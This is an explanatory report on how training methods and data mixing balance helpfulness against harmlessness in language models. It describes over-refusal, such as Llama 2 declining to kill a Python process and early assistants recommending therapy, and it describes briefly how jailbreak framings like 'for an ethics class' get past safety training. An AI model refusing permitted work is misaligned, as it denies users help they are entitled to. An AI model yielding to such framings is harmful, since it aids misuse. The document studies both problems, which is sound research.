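# How data mixing and optimization dynamics settle tradeoffs between competing alignment objectives

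## Helpfulness, harmlessness and how a model is trained for both

Developers train each language model toward several goals at once. Two of these are helpfulness, which is how well the model does what the user asks, and harmlessness, which is how reliably it avoids assisting or causing harm. Many studies call harmlessness "safety". Training for either goal adjusts the same billions of numbers, called parameters, so training for one can change the other. The final balance between them depends partly on what the developers intended and partly on how they trained the model, including the share of data for each goal, the mix of examples in each batch, the rule that combines rewards, and the order of the training stages.

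Helpfulness and harmlessness are compatible on many requests. Someone who asks "How do I kill a Python process?" wants to stop a computer program, so a full answer is both helpful and harmless. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) reports that Llama 2, an open model from Meta, refused to help harm "any living being, including a Python process". Declining an acceptable request is called over-refusal, and here it made the model less helpful without making it any less harmful.

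In other requests, helpfulness and harmlessness conflict. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes a user who asks for the current, battery type and wiring needed to ignite a small pyrotechnic charge from 25 metres away. A fireworks technician might need this information, but so might someone building a bomb, and each further detail helps both. OpenAI's model o3 answered in full, then refused when the same question was worded slightly more suspiciously. GPT-5, which OpenAI had trained differently, withheld the numbers and offered safety standards, a list of what to ask the manufacturer and a circuit template with no values filled in.

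### From raw text to an assistant

The Allen Institute for AI trained its Olmo 3 family of models in the usual sequence of stages and released the data and intermediate models for all of them (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across up to 5.9 trillion tokens of text. Midtraining continues this on another 100 billion tokens, which the team chose to strengthen code, mathematics and general knowledge, with some instructions and worked reasoning mixed in. A short stage for long documents follows, and then post-training, which for the main Olmo model meant supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. For the version with 32 billion parameters, post-training took about 9 of the 56 days of training.

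A model that has only been pretrained is not reliably helpful or harmless. Millière (2025) notes in *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* that such a model may respond to a factual question by repeating it or producing variations on it, and that it may well continue a text titled as instructions for making anthrax.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example answers. Some examples teach helpfulness by showing tasks done well, and others teach harmlessness by showing polite refusals or careful partial answers. Imitation is limited because each example shows one good answer but not which other answers would have been slightly worse and which disastrous.

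To create a preference pair, a human or a judge model compares two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers then train a reward model, a network that gives any answer a numerical score, so that score differences predict these choices. They usually assume that an answer scoring d points higher is picked with probability σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^(−d)). A one-point lead then gives an answer a 73% chance of being picked, and a two-point lead gives it an 88% chance.

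Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) puts the reward model to work. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring answers more likely. Left alone, this can push the model into strange text that the reward model overrates. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for departing from a reference model, a frozen copy that is typically the model as SFT left it. The quantity to maximize is the average reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities for its own answers have moved from the reference model's. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from a known result about the best possible outcome under this penalty. For any two answers,

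new odds = reference odds × e^(reward difference / β).

Suppose the reference model refuses a certain request 20% of the time, and the reward model scores refusing one point above answering. With β = 1, the ideal trained model refuses 40% of the time. With β = 0.5 it refuses 65% of the time, and with β = 0.1 almost always. The data and the reward model are the same in all three cases. Real training runs stop short of this ideal, and some teams barely use the penalty. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) set its coefficient at 0.001 in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* and suspected that they could have dropped it.

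Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on the pairs without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues inverted the formula that derives the trained model's probabilities from a reward, so that the reward can be computed from the probabilities. This implied reward is β times the logarithm of the ratio between the model's probability for an answer and the reference model's, plus a constant that cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared. The DPO loss for a pair is −log σ(m), where m is the implied reward of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one. Each update raises the preferred answer's probability and lowers the other's, with a strength proportional to σ(−m). At the start, m is zero and every pair has strength 0.5. The strength falls to 0.12 when the model ranks a pair correctly with m = 2, and rises to 0.88 when it ranks a pair wrongly with m = −2.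 Pairs for an objective therefore lose influence on the update once the model ranks them correctly by a wide margin, however many of them the dataset holds.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. Older methods train an additional network to estimate what reward to expect from a prompt. GRPO instead samples a group of answers to the prompt and compares their rewards. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, it subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Rewards of 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 become roughly +1.7, −0.6, −0.6 and −0.6. Rewards of 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.50 give the same result because the division removes the scale. If all four answers earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from the prompt. Latif, Dailey and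 colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, had this problem with harmful requests that a model always answers unsafely, so they added a safety instruction during training to produce some safe answers. GRPO was first used for mathematics, but the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes its use for human preferences in general, with the KL penalty in place.

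### Operating points and the Pareto front

A finished model's operating point is its pair of scores, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. Here are four imaginary models, scored out of 100, with three weighted averages of the two scores.

| Model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Equal weights | 80% helpfulness | 80% harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 60 | 75 | 84 | 66 |
| B | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
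| C | 60 | 92 | 76 | 66.4 | 85.6 |
| D | 70 | 75 | 72.5 | 71 | 74 |

B dominates D because it is better on both scores, so there is no reason to pick D if only these scores matter. A, B and C form the Pareto front, where moving from any model to another improves one score and worsens the other. A strict tradeoff exists only along this front, since the developers of D can improve both scores at once.

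The last three columns are examples of scalarization, which turns several objectives into one number to optimize. Which model is best depends on the weights. B is best with equal weights, A when helpfulness counts for 80%, and C when harmlessness counts for 80%. D is never best, whatever the positive weights.

A weighted sum can also miss models that are worth having. If B scored 74 and 76 instead, it would still be on the front, since neither A nor C beats it on both scores, but it would not rank first under any weights. A would beat it when helpfulness counts for more than half, and C would beat it otherwise. Multiplying the two scores would rank B first, with 0.56 against 0.55 for C and 0.54 for A.

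OpenAI used this kind of multiplication in training GPT-5, though on single answers rather than whole models. Yuan and colleagues score each answer from 0 to 1 for both helpfulness and safety, and the reward is the product of the two scores. A fully helpful answer that is seriously unsafe gets a reward of 0. A bare refusal with helpfulness 0.1 and safety 1 gets 0.1, while an equally safe refusal that offers real alternatives, with helpfulness 0.6, gets 0.6. An equally weighted sum would have given the unsafe answer 0.5 and the bare refusal 0.55, so a slightly higher weight on helpfulness could reverse their order.

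Operating points also move during training. Latif and colleagues tested the released 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models on SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests. The base model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of them. After SFT on the branch meant for ordinary chat, the rate was 3.0%. It rose at the DPO stage and was 3.9% after reinforcement learning. On AILuminate, another set, the unsafe rate fell from 35.4% to 4.8% and ended at 9.8%. The unsafe rate doesn't measure helpfulness, which is also part of the operating point, so the later rise could be a tradeoff for more helpfulness or a loss of safety with no gain in return.

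### Measuring the balance

Studies of finished models commonly report two error rates, harmful compliance (the share of harmful requests that a model assists with) and over-refusal (the share of acceptable requests that it declines). Al Hasan and Biswas measured both for 21 open models. On OR-Bench, whose harmless prompts resemble dangerous ones, Llama-3-8B refused 11.12% of acceptable requests and complied with 0.30% of harmful ones. DeepSeek-R1-7B showed the opposite pattern, refusing 0.26% and complying with 29.71%. Both rates were high for Airavata, a model from India (40.70% and 11.70%), and low for Qwen-2.5-7B (0.80% and 0.16%).

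Across all 21 models, the correlation between the two rates was −0.032, or essentially zero. Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that the two failures do not trade off in any predictable way, but the correlation does not support so broad a claim. The models come from makers with different data and skill, and many of them are well behind the front, like D in the table. A scatter of such models can show no correlation even if each developer would see one rate fall and the other rise when increasing the share of refusal data in a fixed recipe. Only experiments that vary a single recipe can determine whether this happens.

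Over-refusal is also a weak measure of helpfulness, since a model that answers every acceptable request badly gets a perfect score. Graded judgments capture answer quality as well. Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers chat with two models at once and converted their choices into Elo scores, a chess rating system in which a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time. The standard measure for reward models is preference accuracy, the share of new answer pairs on which the model picks the same answer as the human. Accuracy depends heavily on the pairs, so one of Bai and colleagues' reward models reached 74% on answers from their earliest assistants but 67% on answers from later, better ones, where the choice was harder. Inconsistent human labels also limit accuracy, since Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers only about 63% of the time.

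The choice of measure can create a tradeoff. If a study scores harmlessness by counting refusals, any safe and useful partial answer looks like a safety failure. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) avoids one version of this problem by counting garbled repetition in response to a harmful request as neither refusal nor compliance, so the two rates need not add up to 100%. Yuan and colleagues rate helpfulness from 1 to 4, with a bare refusal at 1 and concrete, appropriate alternatives at 3. When they compared two versions of a model that differed only in safety training, the version trained to give safe partial help scored more than a point higher in helpfulness on malicious requests, at similar safety. A yes-or-no measure of compliance would have recorded almost none of that gain.

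The scoring averages helpfulness over safe answers only, so it misses any helpfulness lost when a model stops giving useful but unsafe answers. Human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy compared the answers without this filter. They also found the newer version more helpful (it won 53% of comparisons and lost 30%) and about as safe as the older one.

Safety results can also depend on which model judges the responses, and average scores can hide inconsistent behavior. The two judge models that Al Hasan and Biswas used agreed almost perfectly on over-refusal, with a correlation of 0.990, but much less on harmful compliance, with a correlation of 0.356. One judge put Llama-3.1-8B's harmful compliance rate at 0.11% and the other at 1.12%. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) found models that looked safe on average but behaved inconsistently across versions of the same task, much as o3 did with the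 pyrotechnic charge.

An easy test can't show whether a tradeoff remains between harmlessness and helpfulness once most models score near the top on both. In its safety report for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic describes high rates of harmless responses and some of the lowest over-refusal of any recent model. OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 uses harder conversations modelled on real traffic because the company's standard tests had become "relatively saturated".

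### Three things called conflict

Researchers use "conflict" for clashes between values, between datasets and between gradients. These three kinds of clash need different remedies, and any of them can occur without the others.

Millière uses the term "normative conflict" for a situation in which a set of norms requires an agent to do two things and the agent cannot do both. Following the philosopher W. D. Ross, he distinguishes prima facie duties from what one ought to do all things considered. A prima facie duty, such as keeping a promise, can be outweighed by a stronger one, such as preventing a serious accident, and what one ought to do all things considered depends on weighing these duties. Millière argues that preference training does not teach a model to weigh norms this way, but instils a disposition to help and a disposition to refuse, and that the wording of the prompt determines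 which prevails. This is why prompts that ask for dangerous details "for an ethics class" can succeed.

Millière rejects the objection that models fall for such tricks because they fail to notice how implausible the story is. He argues that many of the stories are plausible, and that a student who really did need to rehearse a hateful debating position would pose the same conflict. His main evidence is a set of successful attacks, including some on DeepSeek R1, a model trained to reason before it answers. These examples prove that the weakness exists but don't measure how often attacks succeed. Latif and colleagues tested small Qwen3 models and found that switching on step-by-step reasoning, with the parameters unchanged, raised the rate of unsafe answers by 1.7 to 9.1 percentage points. That supports Millière's doubt that reasoning alone solves the problem. GPT-5's handling of the pyrotechnic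 request is harder to reconcile with his stronger claim that preference-based training is fundamentally unsuited to the task, because a change in the reward helped produce that behavior.

Datasets clash when their labels or their coverage pull a model in different directions, whether or not the underlying values do. Labels clash if one set of pairs prefers a refusal where another prefers an answer to much the same prompt. The clearest case of clashing coverage comes from Bai and colleagues, who collected separate data for the two goals. For helpfulness, crowdworkers picked the better of two replies and the conversation went on from there. For harmlessness they tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful reply, so conversations went steadily downhill. Beyond the opening turn, the data held no examples of a skilful response to a harmful request. It taught what to avoid, and "I can't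 answer that" was enough to earn a high score. Some of the resulting models recommended therapy to users who voiced any displeasure at all. A mildly annoyed user presents no dilemma between helping and avoiding harm; the gap was in the data. The team partly repaired it by using a larger fraction of helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning, and planned to have crowdworkers pick the best reply in future. (Reward models trained mainly on one of the two datasets also did worse than chance on the other.)

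A gradient gives the direction in which a small change to the parameters would most increase a score or a loss. Two objectives have conflicting gradients when a small step that improves one worsens the other, and there is an exact mathematical test for this. Suppose a batch contains a question about how to kill a Python process, paired with a full answer, and a request for help with a murder, paired with a refusal. These labels are consistent with each other, and so are the values behind them. But if the model's tendency to refuse still depends largely on the word "kill", the step that teaches it to refuse the murder request also makes it more likely to refuse the programmer.

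## When data ratio and order would make no difference

If a model, unlike the one in the Python example, could change its answers to one prompt without changing its answers to any other, and its developers trained it until it stopped improving, the data ratio (the share of training examples that serve each objective) and the order of the training stages would often have no effect on the operating point. Data ratio and order affect the operating point because real models depart from this ideal in several specific ways.

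### The best probabilities for a single prompt

For one prompt, write π(y) for the model's probability of giving answer y, ref(y) for the reference model's probability, and r(y) for the reward. Training with a KL penalty maximizes the average, over answers that the model gives, of

r(y) − β log(π(y) / ref(y)).

Rafailov and colleagues, following earlier work, compare π with a particular set of probabilities:

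π\*(y) = ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Here Z is the sum of ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) over all answers, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving the formula for π\* to get r(y) and substituting the result into the first expression turns the average into β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π\*). The first term does not depend on π. The KL divergence in the second term is zero when π equals π\* and positive otherwise, so π\* gives the highest possible average.

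Now suppose that each prompt has only one objective, with recipe requests rewarded only for helpfulness and weapon requests only for harmlessness. Training maximizes an average over prompts, so changing the mix from 50:50 to 90:10 multiplies every recipe term by 1.8 and every weapon term by 0.2. Multiplying a term by a positive number does not change where it peaks, so π\* stays the same on every prompt. The ratio would matter only if one kind of prompt had a share of zero, because the model would then learn nothing about those prompts.

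If a prompt has two rewards, their weights do matter, because the exponent becomes the weighted sum of the rewards divided by β. Raising the weight on helpfulness shifts probability toward the more helpful answers, however long training lasts. *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (2024) treats a more general form of this case.

The effect of order depends on the reference model. If developers train in two stages and use the finished first-stage model as the reference for the second, the first stage multiplies the original probabilities by exp(r₁/β) and the second by exp(r₂/β). The product is the same in either order. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) offers an intuition for this by treating the reference model as a prior belief and the reward as evidence. Two pieces of evidence lead to the same conclusion in either order. Tamine,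 Sakhi and colleagues (2025) prove the equivalent result for DPO and related methods in *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization*.

If developers keep the original reference for both stages, the best second-stage model is proportional to ref × exp(r₂/β). The first reward does not appear in this formula, so the last stage's reward overrides it on every prompt that stage covers. Either keeping the original reference or updating it could be considered normal practice. *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) reports that developers almost always anchor training to the initial SFT model. In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) update the reference at each stage because they consider this closer to how sequential pipelines work.

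### Comply or refuse

In an invented example, a prompt has only two possible answers, comply and refuse. The reference model gives each answer half the time, and β is 1. The helpfulness reward is 1 for complying and 0 for refusing, and the harmlessness reward is 0 for complying and 2 for refusing. The percentages are this report's own calculations from the formula, not experimental results.

| Training | Odds of complying | Chance of complying |
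|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 50% |
| Helpfulness only | e¹ = 2.72 | 73% |
| Harmlessness only | e⁻² = 0.14 | 12% |
| Both in sequence, either order, reference updated | e⁻¹ = 0.37 | 27% |
| Helpfulness then harmlessness, original reference kept | e⁻² = 0.14 | 12% |
| Harmlessness then helpfulness, original reference kept | e¹ = 2.72 | 73% |
| Both at once, weights 50% and 50% | e^(−0.5) = 0.61 | 38% |
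| Both at once, weights 80% helpfulness and 20% harmlessness | e^(0.4) = 1.49 | 60% |

Swapping the stages changes the chance of complying from 12% to 73% with the original reference, but has no effect with an updated one. The number of stages still affects the result in that case, because a second round of harmlessness training would multiply the odds of complying by e⁻² again and lower the chance from 27% to 5%.

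Training in sequence also gives a different result from training on everything at once. Two stages with an updated reference add the rewards at full strength, while equal weights halve each reward, so the table shows 27% for the two stages and 38% for equal weights. Pooled DPO gives a third figure because it fits the average of the labels. If people judging helpfulness prefer the compliant answer 73% of the time and people judging harmlessness prefer it 12% of the time, as the rewards imply, a model trained on an equal mix of their labels would comply 43% of the time. With 80% helpfulness labels, it would comply 61% of the time. The data ratio matters here because both kinds of label apply to the same prompt, so changing the ratio shifts the tradeoff as changing a weight would.

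Tamine and colleagues also point out that sequential and pooled training can give different results, even at the exact optimum. In their test on a small model (135 million parameters), the two methods ranked only 1.3% to 3.0% of held-out answer pairs differently. But their data sources were all parts of one general-purpose preference dataset, so this is weak evidence about conflicting objectives.

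### Where real networks depart from the ideal

The ideal case assumes that the network has enough capacity, training reaches the optimum, the data cover every prompt and answer, the rewards stay fixed, and the model can tell the prompts apart. All five assumptions fail to some degree in practice.

Rafailov and colleagues assume the model can assign any probabilities to the answers for each prompt, but a real network computes every answer from shared parameters. If it has too few to fit all the examples, it must make errors somewhere, and the data ratio helps determine where. Similarly, a straight line can't fit curved data exactly, and giving some points more weight pulls the line closer to them. Capacity can be limited even in a large model, because many teams fine-tune only a small set of added parameters, as Bhandari and colleagues did with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

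Training also stops well before the optimum. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that an explicit KL penalty often has much the same effect as stopping once the model has moved a certain distance from the reference. In that case, the stopping point limits how far the model moves, and each objective's share of the updates affects how much progress the model has made on it by then.

Tamine and colleagues tested whether order still makes no difference when training is finite. They split a preference dataset into nine sources by the origin of the prompts, then trained four small models on three, six or nine sources in three different orders, updating the reference model each time. They compared how strongly the models preferred the better answer in 512 held-out pairs. Changing the order never made more than twice as much difference as repeating the same order with a new random seed.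 This supports the theory for broadly compatible data, but a difference of up to twice the noise could still include a real effect of order. Bhandari and colleagues used more sharply opposed objectives and found that order mattered even when the reference model was updated.

The third premise, full coverage, is especially demanding for DPO, which learns only from the answers in its dataset. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) proves that DPO's guarantees require data covering all possible answers, whereas reinforcement learning on the model's own answers needs only partial coverage. Real datasets fall far short of full coverage. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024), training on a fixed dataset of answers from a highly capable model produced barely any improvement, which the researchers attributed to the small part of the answer space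 that those answers covered. Suppose the invented prompt also had a third answer, a safe partial one, that appeared in no preference pair. The data would determine the odds of complying against refusing, but not the odds of the partial answer. The reference model can have gaps too. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) observes that DPO's implied reward is undefined for any answer to which the reference model gives zero probability, and unreliable where that probability is small.

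Rewards do not stay fixed either. A reward model trained on pooled data already reflects the data ratio before reinforcement learning begins, and GRPO changes the rewards again by rescaling them within each group. On the invented prompt, if half of a group complies and half refuses, each objective's rescaled reward would be +1 for its higher-scoring answer and −1 for the other, which would remove the harmlessness reward's twofold advantage. The rescaled rewards also depend on how often the model currently complies, so they change during training. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) shows that the policies at which GRPO settles do not follow the exponential formula, and that GRPO therefore combines preferences in a fundamentally different way from standard RLHF.

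The last premise, that the model can tell prompts apart, fails most visibly on prompts it has never seen. A large network may fit every training example separately, but its answer to a new prompt depends on what it has generalized from all of them. Bhandari and colleagues measured this with Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, in which less than 1% of the prompts overlap and no pair has opposite labels in the two sets. They measured the share of held-out pairs on which training had shifted the model toward the preferred answer, where 50% means no net change. Training on harmlessness alone lowered the share to 38.1% for helpfulness pairs, and training on helpfulness alone lowered it to 41.1% for harmlessness pairs. In the ideal case, both would have stayed at 50%.

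### Loss weights under long training

A closely related question is whether it matters how heavily each example counts in the loss. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to classify photographs of cats and dogs, using 5,000 of each. They weighted one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the networks classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, the effect had vanished for most weights.

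The explanation lies in the logistic loss, which classifiers share with DPO. When a network can classify every training example correctly, the data are called separable, and the loss never reaches a minimum because making the network more confident always reduces it further. Soudry and colleagues proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) that a linear classifier then approaches the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the two classes. That boundary depends on where the nearest examples lie, not on how often each one appears. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, explain simply why weights don't affect the boundary. Giving an example a weight of 3 is the same as including it three times, which doesn't change where the widest gap is.

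The effect fades as margins grow. When the network classifies an example correctly by a large margin m, the loss is close to e^(−m). Multiplying this loss by 256 is the same as reducing m by log 256, or about 5.5. That reduction is large relative to a margin of around 5 but negligible relative to one of around 500.

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) proved in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* that, on data they can separate, linear classifiers approach the same boundary under any bounded set of weights, although the weights affect how quickly. On the part of the data that a linear classifier cannot separate, the weights permanently affect the solution. This matches the ideal case, where weights matter if one prompt carries two opposing rewards. In a flexible network, however, mislabelled examples are not enough to make the weights matter. When Byrd and Lipton flipped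 5% of the labels, their network learned the wrong labels individually, and the weights still had little effect.

Wang and colleagues dispute the conclusion that weights are useless in large networks. They attribute the problem to the exponential tail of the logistic loss and show that weights stay effective under a loss whose tail shrinks more slowly. In their image experiments, that loss improved test accuracy by up to 9% over the usual weighted loss. DPO's loss also has an exponential tail, so their argument suggests that the relative weights of helpfulness and harmlessness pairs would lose their effect in a very long training run if the model could rank every pair correctly.

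Byrd and Lipton found that L2 regularization preserved some of the effect of weights. It penalizes large parameters, which prevents confidence from growing without limit. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not preserve the effect. With the KL penalty in the ideal case, a prompt's share of the data cancels out because it multiplies both the prompt's reward and its penalty. The share does not cancel with L2, because the L2 penalty applies once to the whole network.

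Early stopping matters more for language models, because the fading is slow. In the linear case, the distance to the final boundary shrinks in proportion to 1/log t after t steps, so the distance left after 1,000 steps takes until about step 1,000,000 to halve. Byrd and Lipton also trained BERT, a language model, to recognize paraphrases. Developers usually fine-tune BERT for three or four passes through the data, but predictions under the most extreme weights took more than 100 passes to settle.

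Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a network on four kinds of handwritten digit, with 100 examples each of two kinds and 10 each of the others. Without loss weights, the network could distinguish the two common digits by step 40 but not the two rare ones until step 183. With weights that compensated for the imbalance, it made balanced progress on all four by step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, weighted and unweighted training eventually reach the same solution, but stopping the two digit runs at step 100 would have produced quite different networks.

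Removing examples has a more lasting effect than giving them less weight. When Byrd and Lipton deleted some of the cat or dog photos, the trained network assigned more test images to the class they had left intact, and weighting the loss to compensate did not restore the balance. A developer who halves the number of harmlessness examples therefore reduces their total weight and also loses whatever the missing examples would have taught the model.

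## The data ratio

When developers change the data ratio, each objective's share of the training examples, they almost always change something else too. Suppose a dataset holds 9,000 helpfulness examples and 1,000 harmlessness examples, a 10% share for harmlessness. Developers could raise that share to 20% by adding 1,250 new harmlessness examples, deleting 5,000 helpfulness examples, or replacing 1,000 helpfulness examples with harmlessness examples. The model would then train on 2,250, 1,000 or 2,000 harmlessness examples, respectively.

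A developer could also leave the data alone and multiply the loss on each harmlessness example by 2.25. Harmlessness would then carry 20% of the total weight, but the model would still learn from the same 1,000 examples. The ratio also doesn't measure quality, which depends on whether the examples show the behavior the developers want and teach the model something new. It can differ from the effective weight, which is each objective's actual share in the parameter update, because some examples move the parameters much more than others.

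### An early sweep

In 2022, Bai and colleagues varied the ratio of helpfulness to harmlessness data while training preference models, their name for reward models. They kept the total at 42,000 comparisons and went from all helpfulness to all harmlessness in steps of 10%, using seven model sizes from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. At either end, accuracy on the missing objective fell far below the roughly 50% that guessing would achieve. A model trained only on helpfulness does worse than guessing on harmlessness because it gives high scores to answers that crowdworkers marked as harmful, such as a detailed plan for robbing a bank.

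When the data contained both kinds of examples, the ratio mattered much less for large models than for small ones. In the small models, average accuracy over both objectives changed gradually and peaked at a particular mix. In the large ones, it rose steeply once the data contained some of each kind and then stayed nearly flat. Bai and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at separating reasonable requests from harmful ones, so they can apply a different standard to each. This fits the ideal case, where the model can tell prompts apart and the ratio therefore has no effect.

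Changing the loss weights gave a similar result. Raising the weight on harmlessness from 1 to 10 reduced helpfulness accuracy by 7.4% in the smallest model and by only 1.5% in the largest.

Even if a reward model works well across many data ratios, the assistant trained with it can be poorly balanced. During reinforcement learning, the early assistants that kept recommending therapy scored near the top of the comparison data's range for harmlessness, but their helpfulness scores were still ordinary. The team concluded that it had trained too hard on harmlessness and not hard enough on helpfulness.

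More harmlessness data of the same kind would not have solved this, because crowdworkers had picked the more harmful reply, so the data contained almost no examples of skilful refusals. The researchers wanted a "hostage negotiator", a model that explains why a request is harmful and tries to talk the user out of it. They partly fixed the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts, which could shift the balance but not supply such answers. In an early trial, they had asked crowdworkers to provoke the model and then pick the least harmful reply, but some found this confusing and made errors.

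### Adding safety data to a large helpfulness set

*Llama 2* (2023) reports an experiment in which Meta's researchers increased the amount of safety data while keeping the helpfulness data fixed. They combined about 900,000 helpfulness examples with 0%, 1%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% of a set of about 100,000 safety examples, so safety data made up at most about 10% of the whole dataset. As safety data increased, safety scores rose substantially and the worst responses gradually disappeared, while the average helpfulness score stayed flat. The researchers suggest that they already had enough helpfulness data to prevent a drop.

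Over-refusal rose even though the average stayed flat. Even with all the safety data, the model wrongly refused only about 0.05% of ordinary helpfulness prompts. The rate was much higher on 210 harmless prompts that the team had written to look dangerous, such as a request for a "Christmas Crack" recipe.

One user asked for jokes to use at a comedy roast. The model trained with 10% of the safety data gave an insult about wrinkles. With 25%, it first refused and then offered some mild jokes, and with 50% it offered none. Across these three models, the helpfulness score fell from 0.66 to 0.48 to 0.41, while the safety score rose from 0.18 to 0.91 to 0.94. With all the data, helpfulness fell to 0.38 and safety was 0.93. Some of the measured gain in safety could be over-refusal, though this is a single prompt. Meta scored the responses with its own reward models, and the safety model gave a low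 score to harmless jokes and a high score to refusing them.

### Newer sweeps

Several later papers started from models that already had some safety training. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (Mou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) aimed to make such models resist jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around safety training. *Equilibrate RLHF* (Tan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) trained with DPO on general and safety data together. Fine-tuning a model on an ordinary task can weaken its safety training, even if the data is harmless. *GR-SAP* (Fang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) and *DataRx* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tried to prevent this by mixing safety examples into data for tasks such as school mathematics.

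| Study | Safety examples | Other examples | Safety share | Effect of a larger safety share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Llama 2* | 0 to 100,000 | 900,000 | 0% to 10% | Safer; average helpfulness flat; more over-refusal |
| Mou and colleagues | 4,000 | 4,000 to 20,000 | 17% to 50% | Safer; general ability falls |
| Tan and colleagues | 20,000 or 60,000 | 260,000 | 7% or 19% | Safer; general ability falls |
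| Fang and colleagues | Replace task examples | Total held fixed | 0% to 30% | Safer up to about 10%, then usually less safe |
| Zhang and colleagues, Aegis data | Added to task data | About 7,000 | 1% in the main tests | Much safer at first, then sometimes less safe |
| Zhang and colleagues, BeaverTails data | Added to task data | About 7,000 | 1% in the main tests | Less safe |

Mou and colleagues found a steady tradeoff, which their more detailed comparison shows can be large. Before training, jailbreaks from one test set succeeded 40.05% of the time against Qwen2.5-7B. Training on 4,000 safety examples alone cut this to 0.05%, but the model's score on a mathematics test fell from 71.2 to 60.4. With 12,000 general examples added, jailbreaks succeeded 16.25% of the time and the mathematics score recovered only to 61.4. Adding general data helped Llama 3.1 8B far more. Its score on a general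 knowledge test fell from 54.5 to 9.3 after safety-only training, but reached 63.4 with the mixture. The researchers read some of the safety-only models' answers and found that these models often refused harmless requests.

Changing the training method in this sweep improved both safety and mathematics. Mou and colleagues also trained Qwen with LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small number of added ones. Using only the safety examples and no general data, they got a jailbreak rate of 7.80% and a mathematics score of 70.2, both better than full training on the mixture had achieved. The fully trained mixture was therefore behind the Pareto front.

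Fang and colleagues found that the rate of harmful answers follows a U-shaped curve as the share of safety data grows. When they fine-tuned OLMo 2 on school mathematics problems, its rate on one test fell from 2.94% with no safety data to 1.67% with a 10% share. Llama 3 8B's rate rose from 0.86% at a 10% share to 8.07% as the share approached 30%. With a harder mathematics dataset, Llama's rate rose from 0.62% to 4.54%.

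### Which examples make up the share

The same ratio of safety data can make a model safer or more dangerous, depending on the examples. Fang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on five tasks, with and without a 10% share of safety data from one of two public datasets, Aegis and BeaverTails. On average, the model gave harmful answers to 6.28% of test prompts without safety data, 3.62% with examples from Aegis, and 31.60% with examples from BeaverTails.

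Zhang and colleagues saw the same problem even with a share of 1%. In their tests on seven tasks, attacks on Llama 3 8B succeeded 20.24% of the time after fine-tuning on task data alone and 59.23% of the time after they added random BeaverTails examples. Both teams attribute the harm to noisy or low-quality examples.

Zhang and colleagues then chose examples according to what the model still had to learn. They gave the model each harmful prompt and compared its answer with the dataset's refusal, using the model's internal activations to measure how strongly each one resembled a refusal. They kept the examples with the largest gap. With the same 1% share of BeaverTails data, attacks succeeded only 13.70% of the time. Much of this gain may come from the simpler step of considering only harmful prompts that the dataset paired with refusals. With an older method that also keeps only such pairs,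 and samples them evenly across types of hazard, attacks succeeded 27.89% of the time.

Two studies give more direct evidence that examples the model currently gets wrong are especially valuable. Fang and colleagues had each model write its own safety prompts and answers, then used another model to find the unsafe answers, usually less than 10% of the total. When they deleted these examples, 4.99% of Llama 3's answers were harmful after fine-tuning. When they kept the prompts and corrected the answers, 0.58% were harmful. Zhang and colleagues replaced every answer in a set of safety examples with the same one-sentence refusal, so that only the prompts differed. Prompts the model had previously answered unsafely protected it better than prompts it already refused.

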